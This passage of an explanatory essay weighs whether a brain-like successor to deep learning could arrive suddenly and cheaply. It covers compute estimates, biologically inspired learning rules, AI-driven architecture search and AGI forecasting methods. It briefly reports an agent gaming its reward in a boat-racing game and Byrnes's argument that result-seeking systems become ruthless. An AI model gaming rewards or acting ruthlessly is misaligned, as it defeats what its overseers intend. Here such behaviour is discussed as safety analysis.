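The estimate of 0–30 person-years depends on a difference between LLMs and brain-like systems. An LLM gets human knowledge early, by imitating text, so it becomes useful long before it could match people at everything. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in chess. Byrnes thinks that by the time it could do valuable work that LLMs can't, its developers would have solved the hard part. They could then make it larger, run it faster and copy it. He can't think of an obstacle that would slow it down, and he challenges anyone who expects slow progress to name one. *AI 2027*, a forecast based on LLMs, assumes millions of person-years of research to cross the same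 gap.

Byrnes points out that the field took only five years to get from the first LLMs in 2018 to GPT-4. He doubts brain-like AGI will come in less than five years, given where the research stands, and doesn't think anyone can rule out 25 years or more.

### Would a gaming card be enough?

GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and Byrnes expects the successor to need a thousandth of that, or 2 × 10²². Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card can do about 8.3 × 10¹³ operations a second, so training the successor on one would take nearly eight years. Byrnes says that training on one card might take many months, and that researchers would more likely use something like ten H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. At their combined peak speed of about 10¹⁶ operations a second, ten H100s would finish in 23 days, close to the couple of weeks he expects. His estimates fit a small rack of chips better than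 a gaming card, but a rack is still cheap and very hard to track.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gave 75% odds that one high-end gaming machine would be enough to run a human-level AGI. Those odds don't cover training it. His underlying estimate was that the brain does at most 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly one for each signal that crosses a synapse, the junction between two neurons.

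A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that a gaming card reaches such speeds only when it multiplies large, full tables of numbers, whereas the brain's signals are sparse and scattered. Memory is also a problem, because the brain's synapses, about 150 trillion of them, would fill 75 terabytes at half a byte each, about 3,000 times the card's memory. Byrnes thinks that most biological detail is irrelevant to what the brain computes, just as a transistor's complicated physics is irrelevant to a computer that uses it only as a switch. He may be right, but nobody can check without knowing the algorithm.

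### "Somebody would have found it"

Such a valuable algorithm could exist even though nobody has found it yet. Byrnes concedes that technologies with so much profit at stake rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come years earlier, but it does happen. People carried heavy suitcases for decades before anyone put wheels on them. Nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, despite a $1 million prize, and Byrnes adds that the proof might be short.

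These examples show that simple ideas can stay hidden, but not that this one will be found soon. The cortex is better evidence because it shows that there is an algorithm to find. But neuroscientists have searched for decades without finding it so far, which is evidence against both the early part of the 5–25 year range and the idea that the algorithm is easy.

### "Language models will get there first"

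Byrnes declined to argue this point in 2025 but explained his view in a February 2026 interview. He imagines sealing millions of LLMs in a box for thousands of years with no new training data. Humanity began in much the same position and invented language, science and the modern economy. He doubts LLMs could do the same, because each new field builds on concepts from the last, and most of what an LLM knows is in its weights. The context window can hold a new idea for a while, but not centuries' worth of new ideas.

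The LLMs could train on what they wrote, but something would have to separate good ideas from bad ones. Byrnes expects an LLM that judges its own ideas to lock in its mistakes and get worse over time. His prediction is strongest for fields where outside checks, such as experiments, are slow or give unclear results.

Byrnes also thinks reinforcement learning has added less than it seems. He cited research suggesting that a reasoning model's first answer can usually be found among a thousand attempts by the model it was trained from. Choosing one attempt out of a thousand takes only about ten bits of information, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Pretraining supplies far more, because a network with random weights would practically never produce the right answer. According to a reader's summary of his later post *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, the difference arises because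 imitation teaches the model something with every token, while reinforcement learning needs vastly more tokens to teach it anything new. Byrnes acknowledged that public research may not reflect what the leading companies do.

Byrnes admitted in the interview that the abilities of 2026 models would probably have surprised him if he had made a prediction. He has also stopped saying that LLMs will "plateau", pointing out that chess programs get better every year without getting closer to general intelligence. His position is now harder to refute, because almost any new achievement is compatible with it. His 2025 example is easier to test. He said that no AI could yet found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help, and he expects that LLMs never will.

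GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar puzzle games don't settle whether Byrnes is right, because each game lasts hours at most and his claim is about years of accumulated learning. He was less confident about ordinary work. He guessed that AI would not soon take over 80% of salaried jobs, but said he had no firm opinion. LLMs could therefore meet a definition of AGI based on common jobs even if he is right about invention.

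### "It would be one more kind of machine learning"

Byrnes disagrees with people who accept that a successor to deep learning may come but don't expect it to change much. He argues that learning algorithms can differ enormously in how much they achieve with the same computation, as transformers and LSTMs did. He expects the next jump to be bigger than that one, and the resulting system to be much harder to keep safe.

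A more serious objection is that neural networks may already do what the cortex does. Beren Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience and AI, has written that machine learning has uncovered many of the cortex's secrets. On this view, the cortex builds a large predictive model of the world, as a transformer does. LLMs would lack the brain's other systems, such as those that assign rewards and choose actions, and AGI could be an LLM with some extra parts.

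The June 2026 essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* supports this view by explaining how people could learn from so little data without having a better algorithm. One reason is their prior knowledge. In a 2018 experiment, Rachit Dubey and colleagues changed the appearance of a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise objects such as ladders and monsters. People took under two minutes to finish the original and more than twenty to finish the disguised version. Another reason is that the brain has about 15 times as many synapses as Claude Mythos is rumoured to have weights, and larger networks generally learn more from each example.

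Byrnes replied in the comments that he was comparing a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with a program that had also learned about the world beforehand. He argued that no existing general-purpose learning program could learn in 30 hours to drive as well as a person, even after the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, because otherwise somebody would have done it. The essay's author thought it about 60% likely that a greatly enlarged version of an existing system, EfficientZero V2, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

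EfficientZero V2 learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan. With about two hours of play per game, it beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games. In Private Eye, which rarely gives rewards and requires long exploration, it scored 100, compared with about 70,000 for a human. The result shows that gradient descent can learn fast games with frequent rewards from very little data, but it doesn't show whether a larger model would be enough to fix the failures in other games.

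Byrnes gives other reasons to think the brain is different. It keeps learning throughout life, and its circuits don't look like transformer layers. It also can't imitate the way an LLM does. An LLM's prediction of the next word is already its output, whereas a child who expects to hear a word still has to work out how to move her mouth to say it. The difference in circuits is the weakest of these reasons, because state-space models look nothing like attention layers and perform about as well.

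The brain could also be a familiar kind of network trained on a different schedule. *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting* proposes that it has far more connections than it needs and learns by making very large changes. Such a network would memorise little and perform badly until late in training, then generalise very well. If so, developers could copy the brain's advantage without giving up gradient descent, but they might still get little warning before the improvement.

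### How simple is the brain's algorithm?

The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information. If 1% of it described how the brain learns, that would be 7.5 megabytes, as much as a program of nearly 190,000 lines with 40 characters each. The genome's size therefore limits how complicated the brain's learning algorithm can be, but not tightly enough to show that the algorithm is simple.

In a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, a commenter adds that a simple idea can still take years to develop. The core of a modern LLM would fit in a 30-page guide, yet today's models took many years of research. The commenter expects the first versions of a brain-like method to be inefficient and to run on huge clusters, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The commenter estimates that even AlphaZero's approach would need 30 to 300 times more computation to get from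 a skilled human level at Go to a strongly superhuman one.

Developers could also combine an early brain-like system with an LLM or train it partly by imitation. This is a strong objection to the sudden jump Byrnes describes, which depends on the new method being almost useless until it is nearly superhuman. A system that used an LLM's knowledge could be useful much earlier, and its progress would be visible.

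Byrnes expects progress to speed up once researchers understand the brain in outline, because about 100,000 existing papers should help them fill in the details. The papers may help with some details, but nobody can yet say which ones describe the brain's algorithm and which describe biology that a computer doesn't need.

### Why backpropagation is hard to find in the brain

Consider a network that multiplies an input x by a first weight w₁ and the result by a second weight w₂. If e is the amount by which the output is too high, the gradient of half the squared error for the first weight is

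e × w₂ × x

Backpropagation uses the value of w₂ to work out how to adjust w₁. A computer can read both numbers from memory. In a brain, w₂ would be the strength of a different synapse, and there is no obvious way for that information to reach the first one. Signals also travel along a nerve fibre in one direction, so the brain would need separate return connections whose strengths somehow matched those of the forward ones.

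Timing is another difficulty, because neurons don't seem to pause while a backward pass carries errors through the layers. Neuroscientists therefore look for local learning rules, in which a synapse changes according to signals available at that synapse.

In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that the return connections don't have to match. They used fixed random numbers in place of w₂, and small networks still learned, because the forward weights gradually aligned with the random ones. In a larger test two years later, this method did far worse than backpropagation on ImageNet, but versions in which the return connections also learn have since come close. So the brain may be able to do something similar to backpropagation, in which case copying the brain would give developers less that is new.

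### Predictive coding

In predictive coding, every layer predicts the activity of the next and adjusts to reduce the errors between them. Suppose the input is 1, both weights are 1 and the output should be 3. During training, the output is held at 3 and the middle neuron's activity, h, settles at the value that makes this total smallest:

½(h − 1)² + ½(3 − h)²

The answer is h = 2, which leaves an error of 1 on each side. Each weight then changes by the product of the learning rate, the error just after it and the activity just before it. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.1 × 1 × 1, to 1.1, and the second by 0.1 × 1 × 2, to 1.2. The network's own output for the same input rises from 1 to 1.32. Neither update uses the other weight's value, because the middle neuron's activity already reflects both errors.

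James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed in 2017 that this procedure can closely approximate backpropagation. But for every example, the neurons have to settle, which on a GPU means many passes through the network before each update.

In a 2024 benchmark, Luca Pinchetti and colleagues found that predictive coding could match backpropagation on sets of small colour photographs. The hardest set, Tiny ImageNet, has 200 categories. The networks had only five to seven layers, and predictive coding fell behind in deeper ones. In 2025 other researchers used predictive coding to train networks of more than 100 layers, but only on simple tasks such as recognising digits.

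### The forward-forward algorithm

Geoffrey Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm in 2022. It replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. The network sees real examples in one pass and false ones in the other, and each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to real examples and weakly to false ones. A layer's "goodness" is the sum of its squared activities, and the probability it gives to an example being real is

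σ(goodness − threshold)

where σ is a curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If two neurons have activities of 2 and 1, the goodness is 5. With a threshold of 3, the layer gives the example an 88% chance of being real. To recognise handwritten digits, the network sees the image together with each possible label in turn and picks the label with the highest goodness.

Hinton's network misclassified about 1.4% of handwritten digits, about as many as a comparable network trained by backpropagation. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the best version misclassified 41%, compared with 37% for backpropagation. Hinton wrote that his method was unlikely to replace backpropagation where power use was not a concern.

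Neither method has matched backpropagation on anything close to a frontier language model. That doesn't show that the brain's algorithm is weak, since both methods are only guesses at how it works. But *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* gives a good reason not to expect much from biological learning rules on a GPU. Evolution had to work with noisy neurons that can communicate only with their neighbours. GPUs don't have those limits, so a learning rule designed around such limits gives up useful information for no benefit.

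### Spiking and analog chips

Biologically inspired learning rules might do better on different hardware. A spiking neuron builds up charge and fires only when the charge reaches a threshold. Suppose it loses 10% of its charge at each step, then gains 0.4, and fires at 1. Its charge goes from 0.4 to 0.76 to 1.084, so it fires on the third step and resets. A chip built this way can save energy because neurons that aren't firing do almost no work.

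Hala Point, which Intel announced in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and uses at most 2,600 watts. Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey surpassed it in 2025 with more than 2 billion. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and uses about 20 watts. In 2025 researchers ran a language model with 370 million weights on Loihi 2, the chip inside Hala Point. They reported up to three times the speed of a transformer on a small GPU, using half the energy.

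Spiking makes gradient descent harder, because a tiny change in a weight usually has no effect on whether a neuron fires, but occasionally makes it start or stop firing. Researchers usually get round this by treating the threshold as a smooth curve during training. The field still depends heavily on deep learning. For example, the Chinese Academy of Sciences built SpikingBrain, a 2025 model with 7 billion weights, by converting an existing transformer and training it further on GPUs.

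Analog chips save energy by using the physics of their circuits to do arithmetic. The chip stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny component. Applying a voltage produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents that meet on a wire add up. Voltages of 2 and 3 across conductances of 0.5 and 0.1 give a total current of 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3, which is the weighted sum that a neuron computes.

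In 2023 IBM researchers trained a speech recognition network with 45 million weights on ordinary computers, then ran it on five analog chips at close to the accuracy of the software version. Training on the chip itself is harder because no two components are quite alike, and backpropagation needs an accurate description of the calculation it is correcting. Hinton designed the forward-forward algorithm partly for such hardware, since it doesn't need that description. But the learned weights may work only on the chip they were trained on. Developers then couldn't copy a trained system onto thousands of machines, which is one of the main advantages AI has over people.

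So far, researchers have mostly shown that these chips can efficiently run networks already trained by gradient descent. Greater efficiency could bring AGI sooner, but it would help deep learning rather than replace it.

### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation would avoid the need to understand the learning algorithm. Researchers would build a connectome, a map of every neuron and connection in a brain, and simulate it.

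The first connectome, a wiring map of a worm's 302 neurons, appeared in 1986, but no simulation yet reproduces everything the worm does. In 2024 an international team published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. The following year another team mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million synapses. A whole mouse brain is roughly 500 times as large, and as of 2026 nobody has mapped one, let alone a human brain.

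A wiring map also leaves out much of what a simulation needs, such as how strongly each connection acts and how it changes with experience. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a model of the fly's visual system from its connectome and found the missing values by using gradient descent to train the model to detect motion. The model then predicted the responses of real neurons well. Deep learning may therefore help emulation, but emulation is very unlikely to reach human level by the early part of Byrnes's range.

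### What compute thresholds would miss

Many AI rules apply only to models that took a lot of computation to train. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and California's 2025 law on frontier models applies above 10²⁶. A brain-like system trained with 2 × 10²² operations would be 500 times below the European threshold and 5,000 times below the Californian one. Lowering the thresholds enough to cover it would also cover many harmless models.

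Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence once the method was known. Inspecting a few giant data centres would then do little good. Governments would have to control the research itself, which consists largely of small, openly published experiments, and he thinks trying to control it is hopeless. He also worries that campaigns against LLMs help researchers who want to replace them, because those researchers can present their work as the safer alternative.

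The usual warning signs might be missing too. LLM companies have to sell their products to pay for the next round of chips, so outsiders see each improvement. The developers of a cheap successor would be under less pressure to release anything. In the 2026 interview, Byrnes compared LLMs to aeroplanes and the new method to a rocket. A better heat shield for a rocket doesn't improve any aeroplane, and an advance in the new method would be easy to overlook because it wouldn't improve LLMs.

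Safety testing would be less reliable as well. Developers can rely on tests done before an LLM's release because its weights won't change afterwards. A system that keeps learning could fail a test of some dangerous skill and then learn that skill a month later. This applies to any form of continual learning, including one built on a transformer.

### A learner without human habits

LLMs learn human habits as well as human knowledge from text. Adam Marblestone told the publication Transformer that models trained on a huge sample of human writing pick up roughly normal human values, or something close enough for developers to adjust. He said a system based on neuroscience "might be pretty dangerous" because it would learn from its own experience rather than from human writing. He thinks the world may have "dodged a bullet" when companies commercialised LLMs first.

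In an early OpenAI experiment that illustrates the risk, researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game. They rewarded it for points, expecting it to finish the race. The agent's training included no information about what people think a race is for, and it learned to score more by driving in circles and hitting the same targets repeatedly.

Byrnes argues that systems which choose actions purely for their results become ruthless by default, because they will be honest or kind only when that helps them get those results. In the interview, he said that if he had to give a number, he would put the chance of catastrophe at about 90%. People are a counterexample, because by his own account they learn through reinforcement and planning, yet they often care about each other. Byrnes thinks innate social rewards in the brain make this caring possible, and he is trying to work out how they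 function so that developers could build something similar.

Developers could also train a brain-like system on human writing, which might give it some of the same habits. Byrnes worries that these habits would fade as the system kept changing its weights to get results. Nobody has tested this over long periods, and the same could happen to an LLM given enough reinforcement learning.

### Are these fears premature?

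*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* makes the most specific case that they are. Most known ways to learn more from less data use extra computation on each example to imagine outcomes, plan and replay past experience. The essay therefore predicts that training an AGI will take at least 1,000 times as much computation as the best consumer graphics card could provide. If that is right, limits on large computing clusters will still matter, although a finished model might run on a single card.

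The experiments described above also give little reason to expect a sudden breakthrough. The best-known alternatives to backpropagation match it only on small images, and most spiking networks still learn by gradient descent. If LLMs stall, a successor would be more valuable but no easier to find. The existing thresholds cover many of the systems causing concern now.

Byrnes would answer that his scenario predicts the lack of impressive results. That is true, but so does a scenario in which brain-like AGI is a century away, so we can't use today's evidence to distinguish the two. His argument about timing is better. People routinely plan 25 years ahead for pensions and climate change, and research on how to make such a system safe may take longer than building it. Studying the brain's social rewards is inexpensive and would be useful even if he is wrong about the gaming card. Restricting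 small-scale AI research would be much more burdensome, and the evidence for his scenario is too thin to justify it.

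## Could AI systems discover the successor themselves?

Steven Byrnes expects people to find the method that replaces deep learning, and doubts that LLMs could. If he is wrong about LLMs, they could propose and test new AI methods and find one that works much better than the rest. Companies would then build their next systems with it instead of deep learning.

If LLMs can help find deep learning's successor, AGI could come soon even if LLMs can never be AGI themselves. A model that can't learn a new job or run a company might still be good at programming, mathematics and running experiments, skills that developers train intensively. Suppose, for illustration, that the missing idea is 20 years away at today's pace of research. If AI help doubled the pace every two years, researchers would do the same work in about six years. A forecaster who agreed with the sceptics about LLMs, and so expected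 AGI in the 2040s, would be wrong by more than a decade.

### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to search for better algorithms. A person supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator, a program that scores any proposed solution. AlphaEvolve picks some good programs from its database and shows them to Google's Gemini models, which propose changes to the code. A computer runs the changed program and the evaluator scores it. Programs that score well go into the database for later rounds to build on.

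*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve keeps its database of programs varied. A database that kept only the highest scorers would soon fill up with near-copies of one program, so AlphaEvolve uses a technique called MAP-Elites, which sorts programs by type, such as length, and keeps the best of each. If the best short program scores 80 and the best long one scores 65, the long one stays, and a later version of it might score 90. AlphaEvolve can also develop several separate populations of programs, called islands.

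Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that one of the system's programs recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power by scheduling jobs better. Another sped up an important matrix multiplication routine by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system found better rules for managing a computer's cache in two days, which had previously taken people months. All these figures are the company's own.

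The 23% and 1% figures imply that the routine took up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. Algorithms have been improving about threefold a year, and matching one year of that progress would take about 110 separate savings of 1%. Such savings could add up, since most past progress also came from many small improvements, but they would make transformers faster to train rather than replace them.

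AlphaEvolve also needs a good evaluator. Google DeepMind set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours, because a mathematical problem often comes with an obvious score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. There is no agreed way to score how promising a new learning method is.

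People outside Google can now use the technique too. Google Cloud made AlphaEvolve generally available in July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's (2025) announcement. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source alternative, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

### ASI-Arch's 105 architectures

ASI-Arch applies a similar loop to designing neural networks. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) started from DeltaNet, the recurrent design that Gated DeltaNet improved on. One AI agent proposed designs, drawing on earlier experiments and about 100 research papers. Other agents trained the designs and analysed the results. The paper's original title compared the achievement to AlphaGo.

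The system tested 1,773 designs at 20 million weights, and 1,350 of them beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues scaled about 150 of these to 340 million weights, where 105 achieved what they call state-of-the-art results. The term is generous, because *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports the same two counts but says only that the 105 beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues then trained five finalists at 1.3 billion weights. The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

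In the results below, perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. Accuracy is the average over 14 tests.

| Model | Designed by | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | People | 17.00 | 51.04% |
| Gated DeltaNet | People | 16.84 | 50.46% |
| Mamba-2 | People | 16.66 | 51.38% |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | ASI-Arch | 15.77 | 52.01% |
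| HierGateNet | ASI-Arch | 16.65 | 51.79% |
| ContentSharpRouter | ASI-Arch | 16.05 | 51.61% |
| PathGateFusionNet | ASI-Arch | 16.18 | 51.48% |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | ASI-Arch | 16.26 | 51.11% |

The best design's 0.97-point lead over DeltaNet could be mostly luck. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that random differences in the starting weights or the order of the data can change accuracy by 2–4 points in models with 1.3 billion weights. If errors on the 14 tests were independent, averaging would shrink a 3-point swing to about 3/√14, or 0.8 points, which is nearly the whole lead. The average is also fragile. Gated DeltaNet scored below the model it was meant to improve, mostly because of a 6.6-point drop on one test.

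The gain in perplexity is more convincing. The full version of *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that WikiText perplexity is relatively stable across eight random starts. All five finalists beat all three human designs on this measure, though HierGateNet's margin was only 0.01.

The finalists achieved that gain but trained 18–32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42–99% more memory. All the models trained on the same amount of text, but in the time the finalists took, DeltaNet could have trained on a fifth to a half more. A fair test would have given each model the same training time on the same hardware.

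Xu and colleagues also used a language model to classify the source of each design idea. For the 105 winners, it attributed 48.6% of the ideas to the human papers, 44.8% to ASI-Arch's own experiments and 6.6% to original thinking. Original ideas were more common among the other designs, at 10.4%. The winners mostly combined familiar parts, such as gates and short filters that mix neighbouring tokens. ASI-Arch therefore seems to have automated real but fairly routine research, and all of its designs still learn by gradient descent. *ASI-Evolve* extends the approach to training data and training algorithms, so its search at least includes the learning procedure.

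### Sixteen AI researchers with different backgrounds

In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) used a much stronger model and far fewer experiments. They gave 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra different scientific backgrounds, such as adaptive filtering and dynamical systems, and had them improve Gated DeltaNet-2, a recent successor to Gated DeltaNet. Each agent kept private notes and could read a shared record of results. The team had 80 attempts and trained 63 designs with about 150 million weights.

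After every agent had had one turn, the next attempt went to the agent with the highest value of

average past reward + c × √(log(all attempts) / this agent's attempts)

where c is a constant and recent attempts count for more. The second term gives neglected agents a chance, since an agent with a quarter as many attempts as another gets twice the bonus.

The winning design adds a list of numbers to the table that Gated DeltaNet-2 uses as its memory. Suppose the memory has to return 10, 11 and 12 for three different keys. The list can store the common part, 11, so the table only has to store the differences, −1, 0 and 1. For each new token, the design updates the list first, then uses the table to correct the remaining error.

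At 1.3 billion weights, the design lowered perplexity on WikiText from 16.05 to 15.74 and raised common-sense accuracy from 52.65% to 54.53%. But its lead in finding facts hidden in long texts was only 0.4 points, down from 4 at the smaller size. The accuracy gains are again no larger than the swings that Allen-Zhu attributes to chance, though the drop in perplexity is probably real.

### How much AI research have companies automated?

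Designing architectures is only one part of AI research. The most direct figures on the rest come from companies measuring their own work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities.

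Earlier figures also support this. Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code in June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic also compared AI and human choices of the next step in research sessions, according to gentic.news. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This comparison is more relevant to finding a successor than the amount of code Claude writes, although choosing a good next step in an existing project is easier than choosing a good project.

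Automating part of the work doesn't speed up the whole by as much. At Anthropic, The Next Web reports, people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. This is an example of Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. If AI did three-quarters of a project ten times faster, the whole project would go about three times faster. Even if AI did that share instantly, the project would go only four times faster.

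The law helps explain why Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Even if the work Claude leads had previously taken 26% of research time and now took none, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters who expect AGI to arrive late should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic's 26% is well below that threshold, and leading a piece of work under supervision may not count as automating it.

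Outside tests have had weaker results. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The study covers only two cases, and Anthropic has since released stronger models, but it suggests that the agents' research judgement lags behind their programming. *EvoSkillRec* (2026), which describes a system that designs networks for recommending products and videos, similarly concludes that replacing an experienced engineer is "not yet within reach".

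Better AI could also speed up the research that produces still better AI. Whether this can sustain itself depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. If a 10% improvement leads to a further 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the total levels off at about 20%. If each improvement led to a larger one, progress would accelerate until something else limited it. Cunningham and colleagues, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), find that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

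AI's ability to discover a successor could improve quickly. MacAskill (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that the total mental work AI can do is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total. But he expects less acceleration in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, and testing a new AI method at full scale is both slow and expensive.

### Can a search for small gains find something very different?

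ASI-Arch and Liu et al.'s team both reward designs that beat an existing one in a small test. Deep convolutional networks would probably have failed such a test in 1995, so a search run then would have produced better and better support vector machines.

ASI-Arch's rules were particularly likely to reject unusual designs. It dropped designs that didn't beat DeltaNet at 20 million weights, and stopped any that trained at less than half the speed. It also discarded any design whose loss was more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that information from later tokens was leaking into its predictions. This is a sensible precaution, but it would also have rejected a real breakthrough with a loss that low.

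A simple example shows how a small test can pick the wrong method. Let C be the amount of computation compared with the small test, and suppose the part of the loss that training can remove is

old method: C^−0.05

new method: 1.1 × C^−0.06

In the small test, C is 1 and the new method is 10% worse. It catches up when C reaches 1.1^100, or about 14,000. ASI-Arch's largest models used only about 1,000 times as much computation as its smallest, so the new method would have failed at the first stage and still been behind at the last.

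Language models may make the problem worse by proposing similar ideas. *LLM-NAS* (2025) describes a search in which an LLM was meant to design networks with a wide range of speeds. Its designs clustered in a narrow range even when prompted for variety. The remedy was to divide the possible designs into groups and search each group separately.

Those who expect search to succeed can answer that these are faults of particular searches. Liu and colleagues' agents did learn from a worse result. One agent changed the order in which the two parts of the memory were updated, which improved perplexity but hurt retrieval and common-sense reasoning. Another agent inferred that the opposite order might be better, and that produced the winning design. Differences in the agents' backgrounds seem to have helped too. Without them, the best design came at attempt 22 and scored about half as well as the full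 team's best, which came at attempt 68. But each version of the team ran only once, and the setback lasted only one step, whereas a new paradigm might look worse for years.

A search could also reward designs for how their results improve with more computation, instead of for a single result. In the example above, the new method is 10% worse at first but only 5% worse with 100 times the computation, so its promise is visible long before it catches up. ASI-Arch's first stage took about 10,000 GPU-hours, so testing every design with 100 times the computation would take about a million. That would cost about $2.5 million at roughly $2.50 an hour, the price implied by Allen-Zhu's costs for large training runs. A leading AI company could easily afford this.

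The trend is useful only if the new method works at least a little at small scale and improves smoothly as it grows. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like system would be almost useless until it was nearly superhuman, there would be no trend to guide a search.

### Better small tests

A more carefully chosen test may reveal an advantage that ordinary benchmarks miss. The best evidence comes from Canon layers, which add to each token's numbers a weighted mix of the numbers for that token and the three before it. In *Physics of Language Models*, a later paper in the same series, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained 64 models to test whether the layers help at larger scales.

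The benefit of Canon layers was mostly hidden by noise with 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens, but it was clear with 1 to 2 trillion tokens. In all four comparisons, the worst transformer with Canon layers had a higher average score than the best one without them. At 8 billion weights, models with Canon layers needed about 30% less training text to reach the same MMLU score.

Much smaller models had already shown the advantage on artificial puzzles. In one, the model reads a shuffled list of links, such as "A leads to B" and "B leads to C", and has to say what comes a certain number of steps after A. Networks with under 100 million weights could follow much longer chains with Canon layers. A search that scored designs on such puzzles could have found Canon layers with little compute, while one that used ordinary benchmarks would probably have missed them.

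Canon layers are a small addition to a transformer, and Allen-Zhu invented both the layers and the puzzles, so this is not a neutral test of whether puzzles can predict a paradigm shift. The result still suggests that finding a successor may depend more on knowing what to measure than on proposing designs. A person chose the measurements here, as in ASI-Arch and in Liu and colleagues' team.

People can keep that role without losing most of the speed. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes three futures that Anthropic considers possible: progress stalls, AI makes research far more efficient while people set its direction, or AI improves itself without them. Anthropic places itself in the second. That may be enough to find a successor, because many ideas in AI existed for decades before anyone made them work. A researcher with a strange idea could have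 AI agents spend a week building, tuning and scaling it, work that might once have taken a team a year. People would still come up with the new ideas, but they could test many more of them.

### What evidence would settle the dispute?

Supporters of automated search need an example of AI discovering more than a new arrangement of familiar parts. The most convincing would be a learning procedure that starts out worse than gradient descent but overtakes it at scale, in tests that outsiders repeat with several random starts. A less expensive test would be to train a model only on text from before 2017, give it a search program and plenty of computation, and see whether it invents the transformer. Researchers would have to score its attempts in a way that doesn't give away the answer.

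Sceptics need more evidence than the modest results so far, which come from searches that screened designs at no more than 150 million weights. Their case would be much stronger if well-funded searches used better models, rewarded trends and variety, and still found only variations on known designs. Repeated failure to rediscover past breakthroughs would also support them. A growing count of winning designs wouldn't support either side. ASI-Arch's count rose almost in a straight line with the number of experiments, but each design only had to beat the same fixed baseline, so the increase doesn't show whether the search was getting closer to a different kind of method.

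## How can anyone forecast AGI when the method may change?

If people or AI systems could find a successor to deep learning at any time, nobody can predict when AGI will arrive by following the progress of a single method. Forecasters extend a measured trend, compare machines with brains, start from the record of past effort, count the ideas still missing, or ask people. Each approach involves an often unstated assumption about which method will reach AGI.

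### Extending the trend in METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compiles the most widely used trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure behind it, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It reflects the task's difficulty rather than the model's working time, since models usually finish a task several times faster than a person.

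METR gives each model about 230 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and σ gives one half. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which can be much shorter than h. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is 71 minutes.

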